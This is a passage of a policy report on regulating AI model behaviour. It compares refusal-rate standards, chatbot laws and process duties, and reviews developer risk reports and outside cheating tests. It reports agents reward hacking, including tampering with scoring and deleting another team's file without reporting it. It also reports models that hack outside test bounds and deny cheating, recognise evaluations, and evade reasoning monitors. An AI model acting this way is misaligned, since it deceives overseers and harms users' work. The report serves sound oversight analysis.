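The duties fall on the company that provides the service, but the 90% mark applies to the model. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output before any other processing, so a company should not be able to reach the mark by adding a filter to a model that falls short. The standard therefore limits the model more directly than the EU ban, under which filters count as safeguards.

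The 90% mark is a requirement in the main text, while the two refusal marks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires the service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, this is a behavioral limit without exceptions, but the appendix turns it into a required result by tolerating some failures. The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, although a company that wants its service registered has an obvious reason to follow it. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given cutthroat competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

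### What a 95% refusal rate proves

If users send a service 100,000 forbidden questions a day, its model can answer 5,000 of them and still meet the 95% refusal threshold. Testing on a sample adds some uncertainty, since a model that fails exactly 15 of 300 questions could, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate of up to about 7.6%.

Because the score is an average, a model can also pass while failing every question on one risk. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of its 17 risks. If a bank of 500 has just 20 on terrorism, a model that answers all 20 and refuses everything else has a refusal rate of 96%, so it would usually pass. Similarly, in the test of acceptable output, a model could fail all 60 questions on privacy, defamation and trade secrets in a bank of 2,000, and its score would fall by only three percentage points. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix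 this, though each risk would need many more questions for the result to be reliable.

Developers can also train for the test. The standard suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimize the model and then test again. This is sensible engineering, but once a model has trained on a question, its answer is weak evidence of how it will answer others. It may have learned to avoid the subject, or only to recognize the wording. The appendix calls for updating the banks at least monthly, which helps if the new questions differ in kind, not just in phrasing. Answers to secret questions from an outside tester would be better evidence, but the testing method does not require them.

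Whether 95% is good enough depends on the harm. One insulting answer in twenty may be tolerable in a service that people can complain about, but a working nerve agent recipe in one of twenty attempts would not be, because a single success could be enough for an attacker. A percentage threshold suits harms that are individually small. For catastrophic harms, the tolerable rate is so low that, by the rule of three, a question bank of this size could not confirm that a model meets it.

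### California's companion chatbots

Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates the company that operates the chatbot, though the law is often described as one on what chatbots may say to vulnerable people. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, most simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can discuss only the game.

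| Subject | What the operator must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Keep the chatbot offline unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing such content, including referrals to crisis services | Process obligation |
| Sexual content for known minors | Take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | Process obligation aimed at a specific output |
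| Pretending to be human | Display a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Fixed output |
| Long sessions with known minors | Display a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Fixed output |

An operator does not necessarily violate the act if its chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. A court would ask whether the company maintained the required protocol, and perhaps whether a protocol that failed so badly counts as one. By contrast, a log or a screenshot can settle whether the three-hour reminder appeared.

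The act does not prescribe any test. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and which protocols they have for suicidal ideation. The number of referrals shows how often the safeguard was triggered, but not how often the chatbot kept talking when it should have made a referral.

SB 243 has stronger enforcement than SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. But the violations that are easiest to prove, such as a missing reminder, will seldom injure anyone, and a conversation that causes serious harm may not violate the law.

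On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have set a behavioral limit. The bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom vetoed it because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, Newsday (2025) reported. His concern was reasonable because developers cannot reliably control their models. The legislature could have kept the prohibition and allowed a defense for companies with good safeguards, as the EU later did for sexual images.

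OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the child safety group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots but dropped it after criticism from other advocates, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature passed its own bill, *SB 1119* (2026), and Newsom signed it in September. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that it limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Both rules concern visible actions that a court can check, although the second depends on how well the chatbot detects threats. A legislative analysis of the bill before its final amendments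 also listed annual risk assessments, documented mitigation and a crisis protocol. Even after Raine's death, the bill's drafters relied heavily on process obligations.

### International red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, and to put them into effect with robust enforcement. The campaign's examples included a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves without human authorization.

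Such a line still needs a threshold and a test. If the ban on self-copying prohibits the act, investigators must be able to detect a copy and decide whether moving a model's weights to an outside server is enough or whether the copy has to run there. If the ban prohibits the ability, as the campaign's wording suggests, somebody has to measure that ability before release. For example, a model that copied itself out of a deliberately weak test environment in 3 of 100 attempts would clearly have some ability to do so. Whether it had crossed the line would depend on how closely the test resembled a real data center and how many successes the treaty allowed. Two governments that signed the same ban could therefore disagree about whether a model violates it.

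This is a reason to write the tests into the agreement, and the signatories would probably not object, since they demanded operational lines. A treaty would still matter because developers would no longer choose what to forbid. The EU Code already lists such copying among its serious incidents, so the basic event can be defined.

The institutions are less developed than the definitions. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they studied were in binding law, and that almost every public body for evaluating AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close these gaps before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit. That order makes sense because a prohibition would have little effect if nobody could test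 for violations.

### Which harms a law can specify

The easiest of these rules to enforce cover a narrow harm that an outsider can recognize from the output while knowing little about the situation. It also helps if few lawful requests look like the unlawful ones. The EU could ban intimate images made without consent, even though consent is not visible in the picture. A general image generator can refuse all realistic nudes of identifiable people while blocking few legitimate uses, so it rarely has to find out who consented. Context is a much bigger obstacle where blanket refusals would block a lot of useful work.

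| Harm | Can an outsider recognize it? | What the output does not reveal | Lawful activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Usually | Whether the maker had a legal right, as police may | Very little |
| Intimate images of a real person | Usually | Consent | Little |
| Encouraging a user's suicide | Often | Whether the user is at risk or writing fiction | Some, such as novels and prevention work |
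| An agent's unauthorized entry into a computer | Yes, if the system keeps logs | The owner's authorization | Much security testing |
| Help with a biological weapon | Often only by an expert | The user's purpose and skills | Much medical research |
| Manipulation of a whole population | Seldom from a single message | The combined effect on people's decisions | Advertising and campaigning |
| Loss of control | Perhaps only once it is well under way | How the model would act in situations nobody has tested | Ordinary autonomous work |

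Of the severe harms, unauthorized entry into computer systems is the most promising target for a legal limit on model behavior. Entry is a discrete event, and the operator can tell an agent which systems it may enter, so its authorization can be on record before it starts. General laws already prohibit people from entering systems without authorization.

Legislators could also set specific limits for some of the other risks. The Chemical Weapons Convention names particular toxic chemicals, and a law could forbid AI systems from giving the public complete instructions for making the deadliest of them. Few people have a lawful need for those instructions, and a chemist could judge whether an answer contained them. The limit would not cover help with a new agent, or a plan that a user assembled from many harmless-looking answers, possibly from several models. Hazardous biological information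 overlaps more with legitimate research, so a legislature could probably set specific limits on less of it.

Loss of control is the risk least suited to laws that limit what a model may do. A law can forbid some of its visible signs, such as a model disabling its own monitoring or copying itself to another server. But the underlying danger is a tendency to resist correction, which may produce no forbidden output until the model has an opportunity to act on it, when a fine would be of little use.

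## What process duties have achieved in other industries

Process obligations may be the main legal tool for a risk like loss of control. Other industries have worked under them for decades, and the best evidence that such obligations can reduce harm comes from American laws on toxic chemicals.

### Planning laws and toxic releases

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to plan how to reduce the risk. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a review of regulatory methods, notes that such laws need not require firms to carry out their plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. She compared the change in toxic releases at plants under planning laws with the change at other plants, so that a decline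 shared by both groups would not be attributed to the laws.

Plants under the laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than similar plants did, according to Coglianese and Nash, who were describing results that Bennear had presented earlier. Later reviews of the evidence put the difference at roughly 30% and found that it was no longer detectable after about six years. Plants under the laws were also more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for instance by using less of a chemical.

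The effect may have faded because firms find the cheap savings when they write their first plan, such as fixing a leaking valve or dropping a solvent the plant never needed. At a Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarized, many participants thought that the largest environmental gains required heavy investment, and doubted that planning duties alone could make firms pay for it. AI developers release new models every few months, so they may keep finding cheap fixes for longer. But their most expensive safety measure is often delaying a release, and a planning duty may have little effect on whether they do so.

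The data on toxic releases, which plants report themselves, are also incomplete because they cover only chemicals that a plant handles in quantities above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant that releases 3,000 of the 10,500 pounds it uses cuts its use to 9,900. Its real releases fall by perhaps 170 pounds, but its reported releases fall by 3,000 because it no longer has to file. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied this effect in Massachusetts. According to a research summary from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the thresholds may account for up to 40% of the reported decline in that state.

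This does not invalidate the 2007 result, since plants in every state report under the same federal thresholds. But it could bias the comparison if a planning law gave plants an extra reason to get below those thresholds. AI laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation could create a similar blind spot.

Planning was probably not the only cause of the fall either. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and tried to separate out pollutants that other rules already covered. It found that state pollution-prevention programs cut a plant's average releases by 11% to 15%. These programs mostly offered advice, training, grants and awards. Some states also charged fees and penalized plants that failed to report, but these measures made a difference only for chemicals that regulators could easily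 monitor. Massachusetts provided technical help and charged fees alongside its planning law, so free advice may explain part of the fall there.

Researchers at the Harvard conference presented three other studies, with weaker results.

| Program | What the researchers compared | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial customers required suppliers to adopt an environmental management system | 3,200 manufacturing plants, with and without the requirement | More improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but no significant difference elsewhere | Managers reported their own results |
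| The EPA invited metal finishers to adopt better management and ambitious goals | About 300 participating firms with their own 1992 baseline | Lower environmental impact, but at best a limited effect from the program | Many improvements came before the program started in 1998 |
| The EPA set goals for cleaning up the Charles River in Boston | The river's water quality over time | Significant improvement | Inspections and enforcement actions played a major role |

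Voluntary programs are particularly hard to evaluate because firms that already care about pollution are the most likely to join. One conference participant called the management system "an epiphenomenon", a by-product of the same commitment that reduces pollution. This problem affects Bennear's study less because legislatures decided which plants had to plan.

### Food plants and the value of counting

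American food regulators call their version of this approach hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett as evidence that foodborne illness decreased after the juice industry became subject to a HACCP rule.

The record for meat is more mixed. The US Department of Agriculture had phased in its hazard-analysis rule by 2000. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared infections in 2004 with the average for 1996 to 1998, and found 42% fewer from the most dangerous strain of *E. coli* and 40% fewer from *Listeria*, but only 8% fewer from *Salmonella*. The study had no comparison group, and the same rule introduced *Salmonella* limits and government testing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the plants' hazard-analysis plans.

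Hazard plans in chicken plants did not prevent an increase in *Salmonella*, but the department detected the increase through its testing. It found *Salmonella* in 11.5% of its samples in 2002 and in 16.3% in 2005, although the plants had hazard plans throughout. It then tested plants with poor results more often and later published their names, and the rate fell to about 7% by 2008.

A count is less useful if the regulator cannot act on it. Supreme Beef, a Texas meat processor, failed three rounds of *Salmonella* tests, and the US Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against the department, partly because the meat might have been contaminated before it reached the plant. A company that builds an AI agent on another company's model could similarly argue that a flaw was already in the model.

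### Chemical plants and oil platforms

The federal rules on chemical accidents apply nationwide, so researchers lack a good comparison group of similar plants that the rules don't cover. One study that Coglianese and Nash describe covered nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. It found that economic conditions, regulation and community pressure all influenced accident rates, but this finding does not show how many accidents the planning duty prevented. More than 13,000 of the facilities must have had no accident at all, and most of those might have had none even without the rule.

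Inspections under these rules could be very rare. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The federal process-safety rule covered the refinery, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that over the previous decade the workplace safety regulator had carried out only nine of its most thorough process-safety inspections in targeted industries, none of them at a refinery. BP's managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, but that rate mostly reflects falls and cuts and is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

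Norway, Britain and the United States adopted or extended management-based rules for offshore oil after disasters. Norway did so after the Alexander Kielland platform sank in 1980, killing 123 workers, and Britain after the Piper Alpha accident killed 167 in 1988. The United States made safety management systems mandatory after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* compares the British, Norwegian and American regimes. A British operator must write a safety case, which sets out an installation's hazards and how the operator controls them, and get the Health and Safety Executive to approve it. Norwegian operators need no approval for their plans, and the regulator, companies and unions resolve problems together, usually without sanctions. American operators must submit their plans to independent auditors and let any employee stop dangerous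 work.

The same review calls the British and Norwegian regimes "celebrated" but considers it too early to compare their effectiveness empirically. Bennear (2015) was more skeptical in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*. She found theoretical support for management-based rules, but the limited data cast doubt on whether they were better than prescriptive ones.

That is close to a null result, but disasters are so rare that any result is weak evidence. Suppose a country has one major offshore disaster every 20 years on average, and new rules halve the rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster rises only from 37% to 61%, so neither a clean record nor a single disaster would be more than slight evidence of whether the rules worked. Governments also tend to change the rules just after a disaster, so the following years will usually look better even if the new rules have no effect. For the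 same reasons, the accidents that happened under the earlier prescriptive rules are only weak evidence against those rules.

### Compliance without safety

Some detailed inquiries into disasters show how a company can produce the required documents and remain dangerous. BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico, for example, listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there. The federal regulator had approved the plan. Its review failed, since an official who had read the plan critically would have sent it back.

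The best-documented failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, and BAE Systems should have found it while preparing the safety case, which it completed shortly before the fire.

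Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The safety case did not make the aircraft safer because nobody, including QinetiQ, used the analysis to look for ways the plane could catch fire.

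Leveson thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. This confirmation bias undermines the process from the start, because it comes from the question the analyst asks. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Supporters of safety cases reply that a good one includes the evidence against it and that a competent regulator will challenge it. Haddon-Cave took a middle position and wanted to keep the safety case but shorten it and rename it the "risk case".

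A Model Report under the EU Code resembles a safety case and can be biased in the same way, toward concluding that the product is safe. The Code's testing rules give some protection against this bias. But the company that writes the report also wants to sell the model, which gives it a stronger motive for optimism than 30 years of safe flying gave the people who assessed the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

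Safety systems in mining can fail at individual sites even when senior managers support them. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied Australian mining companies whose senior managers had put serious effort into such systems. At some mines the systems had little effect because local managers were not committed to them and workers who distrusted management treated the procedures as a ritual. An inspector who visited only head office would have missed the problem. An AI developer has fewer sites, but a similar gap could open between its safety team and a product team facing a launch deadline, or between the developer and the thousands of firms that build on its model.

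Sociologists have found the same problem in employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers unsure what compliance involved. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) showed how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. This was symbolic compliance, because the measures were visible signs of good faith that an employer could adopt without changing whom it hired or promoted.

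Courts made the problem worse. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. Once judges accepted the procedures as proof of compliance, employers had less reason to make them serve the law's purpose. The EU Code's presumption in favor of providers that adopt its suggested division of responsibilities could lead to the same mistake.

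Still, internal structures sometimes change outcomes. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making a person or committee responsible for the result did more. This partly supports the Code's requirement that a named executive own each risk, though the workplaces could easily check whether the responsible person had succeeded by counting their managers.

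### The conditions for success, applied to AI

The cases where process duties seem to have worked tend to share four conditions: the hazards were known, someone could count the outcomes afterward, inspectors could judge the plans, and firms had their own reasons to avoid accidents. No study has tested the four together, so this is a reasonable reading of the cases, not an established rule. The National Academies add that regulators usually combine management rules with narrower rules on specific sources of risk, so planning alone seldom explains the successes.

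Factories under the planning laws knew which chemicals to look for. The federal list of toxic chemicals began with some 300 substances and later grew to more than 600, and a plant manager could check it against the invoices. The EU Code gives AI developers a list of four risks, but "loss of control" describes a danger much less completely than "benzene" does. An agent's unauthorized entry into computers is closer to a known hazard, because security experts have studied break-ins for decades. The comparison with factories is weakest for dangers that nobody has seen yet. A duty to search may be the only way to find them. But the Nimrod's engineers missed a hot duct in an aircraft they had known for years, and an unfamiliar tendency in a model is much harder to spot.

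Outcomes, too, can be measured for only some AI harms. Regulators can count break-ins from victims' reports and logs, much as they can count *Salmonella* from laboratory results. Nobody has a similar count of people whom AI has subtly manipulated, and regulators cannot wait for enough biological attacks to see a trend. Even where harms can be counted, a study like Bennear's is probably not feasible. She compared two groups of thousands of plants each, whereas only a few companies develop the most capable models, and most of them sell the same models everywhere. Researchers could compare successive models from one developer, but could not easily separate the effect of a new law from that of better technology.

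AI models are easier to inspect than chemical plants. An inspector cannot cause an accident at a refinery to test its safety plan, but can run an AI model thousands of times in a sandbox and try to make it fail. There are also few enough developers for a regulator to examine each one every year. Process duties may therefore work better for AI than they have for chemicals, provided the AI Office has enough staff for these inspections. But a model may detect an inspection and behave better during it. And while the British offshore regulator has to approve a safety case, the AI Office can receive a developer's reasoning after customers already have the model.

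The last condition is the most worrying. An oil company whose platform explodes loses the platform and some of its staff, and a food company whose juice makes children ill may lose its customers. Planning laws could even save firms money, because a plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it, and Coglianese and Nash think firms readily adopt such changes once a law has made them look for them. AI developers share some of these motives. Businesses will not want an agent that breaks into their suppliers' computers, and several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. But much of the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on strangers, and a developer that pauses to prevent it may lose customers to a rival that does not.

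Firms in the same industry also differ in how much they care about environmental performance. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, in which Robert Kagan sorted managers into five types, from "true believers" who looked for ways to do more than the law required to "environmental laggards" who resisted even their basic duties. The committed firms had better environmental results. AI developers probably vary in the same way, and a duty to plan will have the least effect on those that treat it as a form to fill in. But some companies now regarded as environmental leaders began to take pollution seriously only after a major enforcement action against them.

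## What developers' risk assessments reveal about model behavior

A regulator needs to know how well the conclusions in a developer's risk assessment predict its models' behavior. Outside reviewers have examined one assessment in some detail, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It was published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic writes these reports under its own safety policy, but they resemble the Model Reports that the EU Code requires.

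Part of the report covers misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities that the models conceal | The models are unlikely to have strong ones |
| Misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | The expected harm is low |
| Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
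| Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | The expected harm is low |
| Safeguards against known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Safeguards against pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's analysis of how harm could come about | Sufficient |
| Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | The risk is low |

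Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that conclusion for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

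The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

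METR's reason for agreeing may not hold for the next model. As a rough illustration, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions: the model is capable of causing one (1% probability), it has a tendency to do so (20%), and the safeguards fail (50%). The risk is then 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the first probability to 50%, the risk rises to 5%, even if the successor is no more misaligned, its safeguards are no weaker, and Anthropic carries out the same assessment with equal care.

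According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk "very low" in its previous report. It also revised its assessment of known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, that it had not noticed earlier. A developer can therefore describe a safeguard in good faith when it is not fully working.

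### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could automate research and development, which might make AI progress too fast for people to manage, and METR's reviews of this risk follow a similar pattern. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low, relying partly on a survey about how its models were being used.

METR (2026) found the survey to be weak evidence. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged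 after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

By August, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area, so the tests could no longer measure further progress. METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

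METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

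METR and Anthropic agreed in their verdicts but disagreed about the evidence. The disagreements are more useful to an official than the verdicts because they show what to ask about next. They also matter for enforcing laws that hold companies to their own frameworks. If reviewers with privileged access can say only that a threshold was plausibly crossed, a state attorney general with the public version would find it very hard to prove that it was.

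*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is the stronger objection, since a regulator cannot rely on a reviewer whose work the company may veto. Still, METR's published reviews are quite critical, which is some evidence that these ties have not compromised its judgment.

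### How often agents cheat

Testing a model directly avoids relying on its developer's account. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of these tests covers reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. The researchers put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

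*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

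The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
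| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google has signed the EU Code, yet one of its models cheated nearly eight times as often as another. An official who knows that a company has assessment procedures therefore has little idea how often a particular model will cheat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Google's procedures, because the models belong to different generations and probably differ in size and training. Google may also have assessed them differently. It could have complied fully with the Code in both cases, since the Code sets no limit on cheating.

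As with China's pass marks, the average can hide a fault concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8%. Even at the best score, 0.8%, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks (1 − 0.992^100).

The UK's AI Security Institute had found cheating in more specialized tests in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The models were supposed to find a hidden string of characters by legitimately hacking within a simulated system, but some searched the internet for the answer, attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for leaks. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview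 to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert.

The institute checked its published capability results by hand to make sure cheating had not affected them. A developer that skipped this step could report a score that reflects stolen answers. The EU Code requires at least five random samples from each test, but if a model cheats in 14.1% of runs, five independent samples will contain no cheating 47% of the time (0.859^5). The AI Office would need 20 samples for a 95% chance of seeing any cheating, and it can ask for more than five only if it has a reason to suspect a problem. An automated check may not provide that reason, because neither questioning the models nor reading their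 written reasoning caught all the cheating.

The institute thinks that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on capability. If so, developers can influence how much their models cheat, and the differences in Gray Swan's results partly reflect their choices.

### From small cheats to severe risks

Gray Swan classifies reward hacking under loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess. Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than preventing people from shutting a model down, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that the two are connected. Anthropic research from August, described by InternetUA, gives this some experimental support. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave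 in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model further, although it does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

The tracker also covers risks closer to those in the law. It measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% | 8.0% | 10 |
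| Help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4 |
| Help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 6.2% | 2 |

Astra does better on all three, but its advantage shrinks as the harm becomes more severe. Its safeguards against biological misuse fail more than three times as often as it cheats. A regulator could not reliably infer one of these rates from another, so it would need to test each risk separately. The safeguard failure rates come from attacks designed to defeat the safeguards, whereas Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary work. A successful jailbreak is also only one step toward a weapon.

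### When a model recognizes the test

All these figures are less informative if models behave differently when they recognize a test. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, but OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

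A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent recognizes a fraction *a* of its tests and never cheats in those, but cheats at its usual rate *r* in the rest. Its measured rate is then

(1 − *a*) × *r*.

An agent that recognizes 90% of tests, never cheats when it does, and cheats in 8% of real tasks would score 0.8%. An agent that recognizes no tests and cheats in 0.8% of real tasks would get the same score. OpenAI's finding does not establish that Astra is the first kind of agent, and Gray Swan's score may be accurate. Recognizing tests could also raise the measured rate, if a model treats an obviously artificial task as a puzzle in which the rules don't matter. An official who has only the score cannot tell which of these cases applies.

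Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model may still detect that the setting looks artificial. Monitoring the model's reasoning for suspicion helps only if the suspicion appears there, so Astra's skill at evading monitors matters.

METR (2026) had already raised this problem in its review of an earlier Anthropic assessment, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work it was given. METR disagreed mainly over evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken the company's evidence that the model was aligned. In its August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

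That admission is honest and useful, but it is unclear what should follow from it under a process obligation. The Code requires developers to minimize the risk that a model hides its abilities during tests, and a developer that tries the known methods and reports their limits has probably complied. The regulator then has a complete file, but the most important evidence in it may be unreliable. Under a behavioral limit, the developer would still be responsible if the model behaved worse in real use than in its tests.

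### Who decides what "safe" means

Developers also choose the standard for judging the evidence. METR wrote of "confidently ruling out" misalignment, while Anthropic aimed to show that the risk was low. Both can be right about the same evidence, because no law specifies how much confidence a developer needs. The Code's acceptance decision likewise depends on criteria the provider writes.

Developers can change these standards. Between one risk report and the next, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, such as finding that a threshold measures the wrong thing. But they make reports harder to compare, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a change corrects a flaw or weakens the company's commitment.

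*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker, separate framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that binds itself to a mistaken rule in a fast-moving field may end up less safe. But regulators can enforce less when a company moves its firmest promises out of the legally enforceable document.

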